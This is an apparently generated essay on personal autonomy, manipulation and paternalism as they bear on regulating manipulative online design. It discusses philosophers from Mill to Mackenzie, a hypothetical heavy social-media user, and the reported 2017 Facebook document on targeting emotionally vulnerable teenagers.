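# Autonomy as a reason to regulate manipulation, and the limits of paternalism

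## What autonomy, manipulation and paternalism mean

The European Union and several US states have passed rules against manipulative design on websites and apps. They often justify these rules by saying that such design damages personal autonomy, which is people's ability to govern their own lives by their own reasons and motives. Philosophers have also long used autonomy to object to laws that overrule people for their own good. Autonomy can therefore be a reason both for and against regulation, sometimes in the same case.

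Suppose a traveller buys a flight online. On the payment page, the airline has already ticked the box for travel insurance and added the premium to the total. She could untick it in a second, but she does not notice and pays for cover she did not want. Brenncke (2023) uses the pre-ticked insurance box as an example in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, a study of EU consumer law, along with shops that add items to the basket without the buyer's knowledge. Nobody forced the traveller to buy the insurance, and the box and the price were on the screen. If the airline wronged her, the wrong must have something to do with how she came to buy it.

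### Personal autonomy

John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. This personal autonomy differs from Immanuel Kant's moral autonomy, which is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. People can exercise personal autonomy in any part of life, and it has no particular connection with behaving well. For example, a miser who turns down insurance out of pure stinginess may be fully autonomous in doing so. Only personal autonomy is relevant here because, as Brenncke points out, EU consumer law does not require shoppers to follow Kantian principles.

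On Christman's account, autonomy also differs from freedom. Freedom concerns the ability to act, while autonomy concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act. The traveller was free to untick the box, so if her complaint is about more than the money, it must be about autonomy.

Personal autonomy has an internal and an external condition. The internal condition, self-determination, is that the person decides on the basis of reasons she is aware of and understands. (Some theories also require reflective endorsement, meaning that she would approve of her own desire or choice after considering it.) The external condition, procedural independence, is that the decision is free of distorting influences such as coercion and manipulation. The traveller's purchase meets neither condition. She had no reason for buying the insurance, because she did not know she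 was buying it, and the airline's design kept her from knowing. A decision can also fail only the internal condition. Someone who ticks an empty box in a hurry, without thinking, has not decided on the basis of reasons, but nobody has interfered with him.

The word "distorting" is hard to define because friends' recommendations and advertisers' appeals to feelings routinely influence people. Brenncke accepts that self-government does not require isolation from such influences, and that the hard part is separating those that violate autonomy from those that do not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christman raises the possibility that independence has no fixed meaning until we know which kinds of independence self-rule requires. If that is right, a legislator cannot list forbidden influences and leave the question of self-determination for later, because the list presupposes an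 answer to it.

A person can have the capacity to decide autonomously without using it on a given occasion. A shopper who could weigh the information in front of her but buys on a whim, or because a friend did, is still an autonomous person on Brenncke's account. Attention is scarce, and people may reasonably settle small matters without reflection. Brenncke calls this a person's "individual management style", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Richard Double. The case changes when someone else causes the lack of reflection. Brenncke therefore reads the EU's rules as protecting consumers' ability to make informed decisions, not as guaranteeing that any particular decision is informed.

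A person can also have the capacity for autonomy in some areas of life and lack it in others. Christman's example is the addicted smoker, who is autonomous in general but may be helpless over smoking. The required level of capacity can be set high or low. Basic autonomy, in Christman's terms, is the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself, and any plausible account has to grant it to most adults. Ideal autonomy is a state of maximal authenticity, free of manipulative influence, which perhaps nobody reaches. A regulator who held shoppers to the ideal would find nearly all of them deficient, and would therefore have grounds to intervene nearly everywhere.

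### Manipulation and the design of choices

To sell its insurance, the airline could instead have told the traveller what a week in a foreign hospital costs and left her to think it over, which is rational persuasion. It could also have threatened to cancel the ticket she had already paid for unless she added the cover, which is coercion. Manipulation is influence that is neither of these and that people commonly think wrongs its target, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Plenty of other influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for an interview, which offers the interviewer little rational basis for judging what the candidate is like day to day, but which hardly anyone would call manipulative.

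Philosophers have described this middle ground in two different ways. Joseph Raz treated coercion and manipulation as different in kind. Coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, instead placed ways of getting people to act on a scale of force that runs from compulsion through coercion and manipulation to simple requests. An example from the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King fits this scale. A doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will cause displeasure, and the patient, still unconvinced, takes it because refusing is awkward. The pre-ticked box fits Raz's account better because it puts no pressure on anyone. A law based only on Feinberg's scale would need to set a threshold of pressure, and the box would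 fall below it.

The box is a piece of choice architecture, the way options and information are arranged when a person decides. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made the term "nudge" famous, defined it as any feature of choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing people's economic incentives. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a standard example, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Taken literally, the definition also covers the insurance box. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to steer people towards their own goals, while the airline is steering them towards its own revenue, but such nudges and the airline's box rely on the same human tendencies. If using a default in itself damages autonomy, then a well-meant default damages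 it too.

A designer has to arrange the options somehow (the box must start out either ticked or empty), but this does not prove that choosing an arrangement on purpose cannot be manipulative. Some defenders of nudges argue that it does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives a counterexample. A man on a packed subway car cannot help bumping into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to deliberately bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

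A dark pattern is an interface design that distorts or impairs users' ability to make autonomous and informed decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers designs that do this "on purpose or in effect", so a company can create a dark pattern unintentionally, whereas most accounts of manipulation require intent. Brenncke narrows the term to designs that exploit predictable biases, such as the tendency to keep a pre-selected option. This excludes coercion, which also works on unbiased people. On either definition, anyone who calls the insurance box a dark pattern is already claiming that it impairs autonomy, so they can't use the label as evidence for that claim.

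### Paternalism, the harm principle and the unsafe bridge

Dworkin defines paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes it will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. Dworkin's 1972 definition was narrower, referring to "interference with a person's liberty of action". *Internal and External Paternalism*, a later philosophical paper, extends the idea to interference with decision-making. Without some such extension, secretly steering someone's choices could hardly count as paternalism, because it leaves every action open to them.

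The airline wants the money, so it is not being paternalistic. A legislature that outlawed flight insurance because it thought the product was poor value would be paternalistic towards every traveller who wanted to buy it. A law that only forbids ticking the box in advance restricts the airline for the traveller's sake, so it may look like what Dworkin calls impure paternalism, where the people restricted are not just the people protected. Dworkin's example is a ban on making cigarettes. The manufacturer harms smokers, but smokers who know the risk consent to it, so the case for the ban is still paternalistic. Stopping a factory from polluting the air is not paternalistic, because the people who breathe the air never agreed to the pollution. The law against pre-ticked boxes is therefore paternalistic only if the traveller consented to the insurance, which depends on whether leaving the box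 ticked was a real decision.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the classic statement against paternalism, the harm principle, in 1859. Under this principle, society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason for compulsion, and entitles others only to advise, argue and plead. Mill excluded children from the principle. In the early essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin found two arguments mixed together in Mill, one utilitarian and the other based on the absolute value of free choice. Because the utilitarian argument depends on consequences, it can establish only a presumption against interference. Dworkin held that even the appeal to free choice leaves room for some paternalism.

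Mill's example of an unsafe bridge suggests when interference might be acceptable. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that an official knows is dangerous, and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought the official could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk of harm, and the man is an adult in his right mind, Mill thought the official should warn him and let him decide.

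Feinberg distinguishes soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism allows interference only with choices that are not sufficiently informed or voluntary, which *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes as not chosen "in a substantially voluntary way". Hard paternalism allows interference even with informed and voluntary choices. Dworkin retells the story of the man at the bridge with a man who speaks only Japanese, so nobody present can warn him. The soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he does and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him. The hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to keep holding him back.

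A ban on pre-ticked boxes resembles the brief stop at the bridge. The airline has to ask whether a traveller wants insurance, and she can still buy it by ticking the box. A ban on the insurance itself is like permanently stopping her from crossing, because she can't buy it even if she wants it.

Neither label is enough to show whether a law is justified. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, an article on the definition of hard paternalism, quotes Feinberg's view that a principle for limiting liberty provides a reason that always has some weight but can be outweighed by other reasons. Brenncke similarly treats autonomy as a relative value, so a design may violate autonomy and still not warrant a law once legislators have weighed the reasons against one.

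### The argument for regulation

With these terms in hand, the case for laws against manipulative design is short:

1. Self-determined decisions deserve respect, including unwise ones.
2. Manipulative design impairs people's ability to make self-determined decisions.
3. The state may protect people's ability to make self-determined decisions.
4. So the state may restrict manipulative design.

Part of the argument's appeal is that it starts from a premise its opponents accept. Critics of paternalism also hold that self-determined decisions deserve respect, and Arneson reports an argument that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whether or not its results are bad. Protecting the ability to decide also seems unobjectionable. A follower of Mill can see it as stopping one party from wronging another, and a soft paternalist can see it as similar to stopping someone at an unsafe bridge to check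 that he knows the danger. The claim about manipulative design needs more support, some of it empirical, because a design that changes nobody's decision is hard to blame for much. The conclusion gives the state a reason to act, but other considerations may outweigh it.

It is hard to say which decisions count as self-determined. If our traveller notices the ticked box but doesn't bother to untick it, she may have decided to buy insurance or failed to decide. A strict standard would disqualify most online purchases, and the state could then claim a say in the design of almost every shop, while under a lax one the pre-ticked box is unobjectionable because she could have unticked it. The choice of standard can also bring in values that not everyone shares. Christman warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that theories which deny autonomy to people who freely choose to live under another's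 authority risk reserving the word for ways of life the theorist approves of. An official makes the same mistake on a smaller scale if they think no sensible person would buy the airline's insurance and infer that the buyers cannot really have chosen it.

The other weak point is that protection may override decisions people stand by. For the insurance box, the burden is a click. It is much greater when a rule removes the option altogether, and an appeal to autonomy does not exclude such rules. Even Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery, however voluntary the sale. Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats this as restricting autonomy in the short run to preserve it in the long run. That is persuasive for slavery, but someone could say something similar about many lesser choices with lasting effects. The autonomy argument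 for regulation would then support hard paternalism, which autonomy was supposed to rule out.

The two problems also make each other worse. If officials set the standard for a voluntary choice high enough, any choice they dislike will fall below it, and they can describe a hard paternalist law as a soft one. The man at the bridge may say he knows the planks are rotten and wants to cross anyway, but the official can answer that nobody who truly understood would want to. Feinberg's division protects the man only if the official can test whether his choice is voluntary without judging whether it is wise.

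## Thought experiments about addicts and implanted values: what reflective endorsement can test

The official at Mill's bridge could ask the man whether, on reflection, he approves of his wish to cross. If he does, the official needs no opinion about what is good for him, which is the appeal of reflective endorsement as a test of autonomy. Much of the theory behind the test goes back to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who was writing about free will and moral responsibility rather than regulation.

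### Willing and unwilling addicts

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have a certain desire. A smoker who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire. If she also wishes the craving would go away, she has a second-order desire.

Frankfurt used "will" to mean the first-order desire that moves a person to act. A second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire be one's will. This is narrower than a second-order desire, which can be a wish to have a desire without acting on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but does not want to take the drug.

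Frankfurt compares two addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it every time. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this identification with a desire. Because of it, the addict can truthfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the craving is in his own head. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. In Frankfurt's terms, his will is not free, because the craving would move him to take the drug whether or not he wanted it to. But he takes the drug freely, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

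Frankfurt also described a third addict, the wanton, who has no second-order volitions and does not care which of his desires he acts on. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug without asking whether he wants to be someone who wants it. Frankfurt denied that wantons are persons. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare call this "a bit stipulative", and Frankfurt admitted in a footnote that the usage was somewhat arbitrary. The example matters for autonomy because it shows that two people can behave identically while only one of them objects to the desire he acts on.

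The theory puts almost no limits on why someone approves of a desire. Second-order volitions need not be moral, and Frankfurt allowed that a person may form them capriciously. The willing addict therefore passes the theory's test, however bad the drug is for him. This should reassure anyone worried about officials who present their own tastes as a standard of voluntariness.

### Why a desire about a desire should count for more

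Second-order volitions may be only more desires. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked whether someone could be a wanton about those as well. Suppose the unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to win, but has no view about whether this wish should itself prevail. The wish is then just one more desire in the conflict. The same question would arise about a third-order desire in its favour, and about a fourth-order one.

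Frankfurt anticipated the regress. His 1971 paper holds that a person can stop it by identifying "decisively" with a first-order desire, after which no question about higher orders remains. Watson objected that this was arbitrary if it only meant refusing to go any higher. And if the decisive commitment is what makes a desire the person's own, the hierarchy of desires is not, since people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

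Watson instead distinguished desiring from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He sees nothing in favour of doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. On this account, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make up a good and defensible life. He acts unfreely when something other than his values moves him, as when a kleptomaniac steals. Watson thought that people usually ask first what is worth doing, and only then want the matching desire to move them to act.

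Frankfurt developed his answer in stages, which Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces from the 1988 essay *Identification and Wholeheartedness*. That essay compares reflection to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking the result forever, but she can sensibly and non-arbitrarily stop once she has no doubt about it and no reason to expect another check to come out differently. In a 1992 lecture, *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt described the end point of reflection as satisfaction, a state of the whole mind that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". The mature version of his answer is wholeheartedness. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, applies it to someone whose motive conflicts with none of her higher-order desires, and holds that she has "all the freedom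 for which finite creatures can reasonably hope".

This does stop the regress, since the person needs no further desire, only an absence of conflict. But that condition is easy to meet. In the 2005 lecture Frankfurt accepts that people can identify with a motive "in weary resignation" as well as with enthusiasm, so someone who has simply given up on changing can pass. People can also get rid of a conflict in unhealthy ways. Peeters recounts an objection by the philosopher David Velleman based on Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred. Velleman suggested that trying to disown half of his feelings made the patient ill, and that this looked uncomfortably like Frankfurt's remedy. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, which identification does not require. That seems right, but an outsider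 who sees an untroubled person still cannot tell whether she has resolved her doubts or repressed them.

The comparison with arithmetic has a further weakness. A woman who checks her sum five times on a faulty calculator gets the same wrong answer every time and ends up certain of it. Likewise, more checking will not help a person if someone has tampered with the values she uses to check her desires.

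### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele turned this possibility into a well-known thought experiment in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers at the same university. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth has thought hard about her life over many years and values plenty of things above philosophy. Their dean would like Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, the dean hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers who secretly give Beth Ann's hierarchy of values and remove any competing values. Beth wakes up a keen and tireless philosopher, and when she reflects on her new way of life, she endorses it as fully as Ann endorses hers.

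Beth passes every test so far. She wants to be moved by her desire to work, nothing in her conflicts with that desire, and she values long hours at her desk when she reflects calmly. If passing these tests were enough for autonomy, Beth would be as autonomous as Ann. Most people who hear the story think, at least at first, that she is not, because the life she now leads was the dean's idea.

Frankfurt was prepared to accept the unpopular answer. In the 2005 lecture, what counts is a person's present effort to manage herself, "and not the story of how we came to be" in the present situation. A footnote in the 1971 paper discusses a similar case, in which someone deliberately makes another person a willing addict. Frankfurt says that both the addict and the person who caused the addiction may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compares them to two people who, unknown to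 each other, flick two switches for the same light at the same moment. Each is fully responsible for the light going on, though neither is solely responsible.

Even on Frankfurt's view, then, the victim's approval does not excuse the manipulator, so a company cannot excuse manipulating its users by showing that they are contented. But the theory counts Beth's present choices as her own, so it has to explain what the dean did wrong in some other way. A law that relied only on present endorsement would also treat the most complete manipulation as the least objectionable. Beth passes the test because the brainwashing was thorough. If it had left her with some of her old longings, she would be in conflict and would fail.

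Mele's case is limited evidence about ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this kind of global manipulation, in which someone rewrites all or most of a person's mental states, from everyday tactics such as guilt trips, and notes that few philosophers have explored how the two are related. No shop or app does to its customers what the dean did to Beth. The story shows that present endorsement is not sufficient for autonomy, but not that every outside influence on a person's values takes autonomy away, since outside influences shaped Ann's values too.

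### Looking at how the desire arose

The natural fix is to consider the person's history. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin made one of the first attempts in the 1970s, with a two-part account of autonomy. The person must identify with her motives, and that identification must be procedurally independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explain, someone who identifies with his motives still lacks autonomy, for Dworkin, if others have influenced him "in decisive ways" that stop us from regarding the choice as his. Dworkin later dropped the requirement of actual identification and described autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or try to change them, but he kept the requirement of procedural independence. Beth doesn't meet that requirement, while Ann does on the facts given.

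This runs into the problem of telling distorting influences from ordinary ones. Dworkin's examples included hypnotic suggestion, manipulation and subliminal influence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* reports wide agreement about brainwashing and addiction, but these examples don't provide a criterion for judging other cases. A legislator also risks circular reasoning. If manipulation is objectionable because it damages autonomy, and "damages autonomy" only means that the person decided under manipulation or another listed influence, the argument doesn't explain why manipulation is objectionable.

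Dworkin began to answer this by separating influences that subvert people's reflective and critical faculties from influences that improve them. A good teacher changes what her pupils want but, unlike a hypnotist, leaves them better able to question it. This distinction avoids the circularity because one can try to find out how an influence affects someone's reflection without first deciding whether to call it manipulation. But the theory is then only as good as our understanding of healthy reflection, and people will disagree about what that is.

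John Christman tried to avoid the problem by letting the person judge her own history. The version from 1991 has three conditions:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come from factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

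In later work, Christman emphasized alienation. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire only if she would not feel alienated from it if she reflected on it in light of how she came to have it. Alienation is stronger than mild regret and involves rejecting the desire as something she cannot accept as part of herself.

The change helps with some cases, such as that of a pianist who loves the piano but whose teacher bullied her into practising as a child. She would have resisted had she understood at the time what the teacher was doing, so on the 1991 version her love of music looks suspect, which seems wrong. On the later version, her love of music counts as her own if she feels no distance from it, even if she hates what the teacher did.

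Beth's case is harder. If one of the brainwashers confesses to her, she may be horrified, and Christman's test then gives the answer most people expect. But her new values put philosophical work above nearly everything, so she may conclude that the dean did her a favour. Christman can reply that her reflection is no longer free of distorting factors. Yet the brainwashers may have changed only the values she reasons from, leaving her as able as ever to follow an argument and notice inconsistencies. To disqualify her gratitude, Christman needs to say that tampering with values distorts reflection even when every reasoning skill survives. He then faces the same question Dworkin did about which influences are acceptable.

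Mele's view considers both a person's history and her present abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, an autonomous agent must be able to reflect critically on her desires and change them in response. For Mele, Beth does not qualify because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values she cannot practicably shed. This explains Beth's case without implying that all upbringing undermines autonomy, since most parents influence a child partly through the child's growing ability to think. It also makes autonomy a matter of degree when an influence works partly through someone's judgement and partly bypasses it, as most commercial influence does.

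### The deferential wife and adaptive preferences

Someone implanted Beth's values, but many people acquire theirs without a manipulator. In the essay *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), the American philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife devoted to serving her husband. She wears the clothes he likes, entertains the guests he chooses and moves to another city for his career. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she treats them as less important than his. She is happy and proud to live this way because she believes it is a woman's proper role. Hill objected that she fails to appreciate her own moral rights. Later writers used her as a test case for autonomy.

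On the theories discussed so far, she probably passes. She approves of her desire to serve, it fits her values, and no brainwasher put it there. If she looks back, she will find her mother's example and a church that praised it, and she may not feel alienated from either. Unlike Beth, she was shaped by a whole society.

Her case is close to what philosophers and economists call an adaptive preference, one that someone forms by adjusting to limited options. The standard illustration is Aesop's fox, who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A much grimmer, real example is that of women in some poor households who go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need, and who think this is right. Even if a starving woman endorses her hunger, it is hard to conclude that the law has no reason to intervene.

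Feminist philosophers developed theories of relational autonomy partly in response to such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, the term covers attempts to rethink autonomy without assuming a self that exists apart from its social ties. Many of these theories are also substantive, meaning that they include requirements for the person's values, self-regard or circumstances, as well as for how she reflects. These requirements differ considerably between theories.

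Marina Oshana's theory is the furthest from Frankfurt's. For Oshana, being autonomous means actually controlling one's life, which requires a reasonable range of options and relationships in which nobody else has the power to decide. A contented slave isn't autonomous, whatever he thinks of slavery and however freely he formed that view. The deferential wife isn't autonomous if her husband controls the money and the decisions. She might be more autonomous if she knew she could leave tomorrow.

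Natalie Stoljar judges whether a choice is autonomous by the content of the norms behind it. Stoljar's main example, from 2000, was a sociological study of women at a California abortion clinic who had taken risks with contraception. Some had reasoned carefully, but partly from norms such as the idea that a decent woman does not plan to have sex. Stoljar argued that procedural theories would count many of these decisions as autonomous, and that this is a mistake because false and oppressive norms about women shaped the reasoning. The deferential wife's belief about a woman's proper role is a norm of the same kind.

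Catriona Mackenzie's requirement is weaker. A self-governing person must see herself as having the authority to run her own life and answer for her choices, and she can only sustain this attitude if others recognise that authority too. The requirement doesn't restrict what she chooses. In Paul Benson's example of how someone can lose this attitude, a woman's trusted husband, a doctor, convinces her that she is unstable, and she stops relying on her reasoning although it is intact. On Mackenzie's view, the deferential wife fails the requirement if she thinks her judgement is worth less than her husband's, but may meet it if she considers herself his equal and has decided to put him first.

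The standard objection is that such theories justify paternalism towards people whose values the theorist dislikes. If a devout woman's choices are not autonomous because of the norms they rest on, even a soft paternalist seems free to overrule her. Uma Narayan gave the example of women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who veil and live in seclusion. They resented parts of the practice and valued others, and they knew the consequences of defying it. Narayan thought that outsiders who see them as dupes miss how much they bargain, and that the state should treat a normal adult's choices as autonomous unless someone has coerced her outright. Serene Khader has argued that many supposed adaptive preferences are sensible trade-offs by people with bad options. The hungry woman may think that she deserves food but that a quarrel would harm her more than missing a meal.

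Defenders of substantive theories have two replies. The more common one is that a finding about someone's autonomy does not settle what others may do about it. Christman reports in *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988) that Feinberg doubted "autonomy" has a single meaning and separated the capacity to govern oneself from the actual condition of doing so. Feinberg also recognised a sense in which autonomy is a right, a person's sovereign authority over her own life. A woman can fall short of the actual condition and keep the right, just as a country with a weak government keeps its borders. This is a good reply, but it only works if the standard a person must meet to avoid being overruled is much lower than the standard for full autonomy, so a theorist who uses the demanding standard for both has no answer to Narayan.

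The other reply concerns what the state should change. Mackenzie discusses a patient who asks to die after an amputation and after her husband has left her, and who has come to see her life as worthless. Mackenzie thinks respect for her autonomy calls for doctors to help her regain a sense of her own worth before she decides, rather than obey her at once or override her. For the deferential wife, this means laws on property, divorce and employment that make it possible for her to live differently. The state can pass such laws without ruling on whether her devotion is authentic. They are not neutral, since they tend to weaken the way of life she values, but she can still go on as before if she likes.

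### Three hours a night

None of these writers had social media in mind, but their theories can be applied to an ordinary case of its use. Owen scrolls through a video feed for three hours every night. When a friend asks about it, he thinks it over and says that he likes it, works hard, and would not want to spend his evenings differently. This opinion comes partly from the feed, though nobody at the company set out to change his view of scrolling. The ranking system picks whatever keeps people like him watching, and over two years it has shown him many clips saying that everyone needs to unwind and that people who give up their phones are smug.

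Owen passes the test in Frankfurt's 1971 theory, because he wants to scroll and wants that desire to move him. If he could not stop even if he tried, he is a willing addict, who scrolls freely although his will is not free. Wholeheartedness is a slightly stricter test. If he sometimes lies awake wishing he had gone to bed at eleven, he fails it, though he could pass by giving up the wish.

Watson's theory applies to Owen's case better than it first seems to. Watson noted that some desires "color" a person's judgement, so that he is inclined to call their objects worthwhile only while the desires last. It therefore matters whether Owen gives the same answer on Sunday morning as he does at 1 a.m. Watson also thought that people can pick up attitudes from their surroundings and express them in the language of value without really valuing anything, as when someone feels that divorce is wicked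 but sees no reason to think so. When Owen says he needs to switch off, he may be expressing a considered view or repeating a phrase he has heard four hundred times.

On the historical theories, whether Owen is autonomous about his scrolling depends partly on how the feed shaped his approval of it. For Dworkin, his approval fails if the feed subverted his ability to think critically about scrolling. One could say that the feed only showed him opinions, as a newspaper does, or that it showed him one side of a question in which its owner had an interest, late at night when he was too tired to argue. Dworkin's theory does not settle which description is right. For Christman, the answer depends on how Owen would feel if he saw how his opinion came about. He might not mind, just as he doesn't mind that he got his love of football from his father's television, or he might feel sick. Two men with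 the same habits and the same history on the app could react differently, and then one would be autonomous about his scrolling and the other would not. Mele's conditions count less against the feed than against the dean, because Owen still has his other values and could probably change his mind.

Most substantive theories would also count Owen as autonomous. Nobody rules his life, and he can delete the app, which should satisfy Oshana if he has something else to do with his evenings. If he works late and all his friends are on the app, his contentment begins to look like that of the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. The idea that one deserves a rest is not the kind of oppressive norm Stoljar has in mind. For Mackenzie, his autonomy would also depend on whether he thinks he is capable of anything better.

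| Theory | Condition for autonomy | Owen's case | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1971 | He wants the desire to scroll to be the one that moves him | Passes | Wishing that he did not want to scroll |
| Frankfurt, wholeheartedness | No conflict with this desire at any higher order | Passes if he has no such conflict | A lasting wish to want something else |
| Watson | Scrolling fits what he values in a cool moment | Passes if his approval lasts | Approval that appears only while he scrolls |
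| Mele | He can reflect on the value and shed it, or did not acquire it through a bypassing of his judgement | Probably passes | An ingrained value that bypassed his judgement |
| Dworkin | No influence subverted the reflection behind his approval | Unclear | Evidence of what the feed does to users' reflection |
| Christman | He would not feel alienated from the desire on learning how it arose | Depends on Owen | His reaction to the facts |
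| Oshana | He has real options and nobody else controls his life | Probably passes | No workable alternative to the app |
| Stoljar | His choice does not rest on false, oppressive norms | Probably passes | Clips that teach him such a norm |
| Mackenzie | He regards himself as entitled and able to direct his life | Passes on what we know | A belief that his own judgement counts for nothing |

The verdicts disagree mainly because the theories count different facts as relevant. Owen's approval of his evenings, however sincere, cannot show how he came to approve of them. But his case is much weaker than Beth's, and the evidence in the table falls well short of establishing that he is a victim of manipulation.

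### What a regulator could observe

The versions of Owen differ mostly in their mental states. A regulator can see that he watched for three hours, but the record would be the same whether he was a willing user, an unwilling one or a wanton. Watson conceded that the line between valuing and merely wanting is hard to draw "in behavioral terms", because to value something is partly to be disposed to pursue it.

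Asking people instead is harder than it sounds, for reasons set out in *Autonomy, Second-Order States, and Critical Reflection*, a doctoral thesis on Dworkin's theory. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that competing descriptions of someone's beliefs and desires can fit the same behaviour, so behaviour may not reveal whether a person has second-order desires. Psychological research suggests that people lack introspective access to their own mental processes, so their reports may not settle the question either. The thesis proposes that reports become trustworthy if we count only the results of conscious critical reflection. That may work for people who have reflected, but not for the many who never considered the matter until they were surveyed. Even an accurate report of what Owen approves of leaves out why he approves of it. Experiments on whether users adopt limits on their own use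 offer better evidence, though more about groups than about individuals.

Christman's test requires Owen to learn how the feed shaped his opinion, but he has no way to find out, because the company holds the record of what it showed him and why. A regulator cannot run this thought experiment on millions of users, but it can require the company to disclose how the ranking works and what it selects for, so that users who care about the history of their habits can at least ask about it.

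The conditions under which people choose are much easier to inspect than whether they approve of their own desires. Investigators can check whether a box starts out ticked, whether a feed ends, how many steps it takes to leave and whether a setting stays off once someone turns it off. They can also demand the results of a company's own experiments, which may show that a design change altered people's behavior without giving them new information. EU consumer law's model of a self-determined decision likewise relies on something easier to examine, namely what people know and understand.

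Rules about the conditions of choice also do less harm when they are wrong. Suppose a regulator judged individual choices and decided that spending three hours a night on the feed cannot be autonomous. It would overrule Owen whether he has thought about his evenings and stands by them or would be appalled by how he came to approve of them, and it has no reliable way to tell which is true. It wouldn't need to know if it instead required the feed to pause after an hour and ask whether he wants to go on. He could continue with a tap if he stands by his evenings, and otherwise he would have a chance to think about them that the feed did not give him before.

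This is an advantage, but it does not prove neutrality. Someone has to decide that an hour is the right interval between pauses, and that an endless feed subverts reflection but a long novel does not. These decisions rest on views about good reflection that Dworkin's critics would recognise. Pauses can also be so frequent that they become a punishment for scrolling. But officials can publicly defend a judgement about a kind of design with evidence about its effects on many people, and a court can review it. A judgement that one man's contentment is not really his own is much harder for anyone, including him, to check.

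## Adverts aimed at insecure teenagers: why manipulation is wrong

Facebook allegedly helped advertisers reach teenagers at the moments when they felt worst about themselves. If it did, somebody chose those moments on purpose, whereas nobody set out to change Owen's mind about scrolling. That makes the Facebook case a better one for asking what manipulation is and why it is wrong.

### The leaked document and the later testimony

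On 1 May 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a confidential document from Facebook's Australian office. The 23-page document listed emotional states that the company could supposedly detect in young users, including "worthless", "insecure" and "a failure", according to *Leak reveals Facebook ad campaign targeting teens' emotional states*, a news summary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to the news site SFist (2017), two Australian executives wrote the document, reportedly for a pitch to a major bank, and it mentioned "moments when young people need a confidence boost". The underlying data covered 6.4 million young people at school, at university or in work, according to The Conversation's *Protecting young people's privacy as Facebook claims it can identify their anxieties*.

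Facebook first apologised and then changed its position, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook denies it manipulates vulnerable teens for advertising*. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook called the article misleading and denied that it offered "tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that a researcher had analysed anonymous and aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had ever used the analysis to target adverts. Facebook admitted that the research had skipped its normal review.

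Aggregated data can still be useful to an advertiser. The Conversation mentions a finding from Facebook data that young people tend to express "anticipatory emotions" early in the week and "reflective" ones at the weekend. A company could time its adverts by that pattern without knowing how any particular teenager felt.

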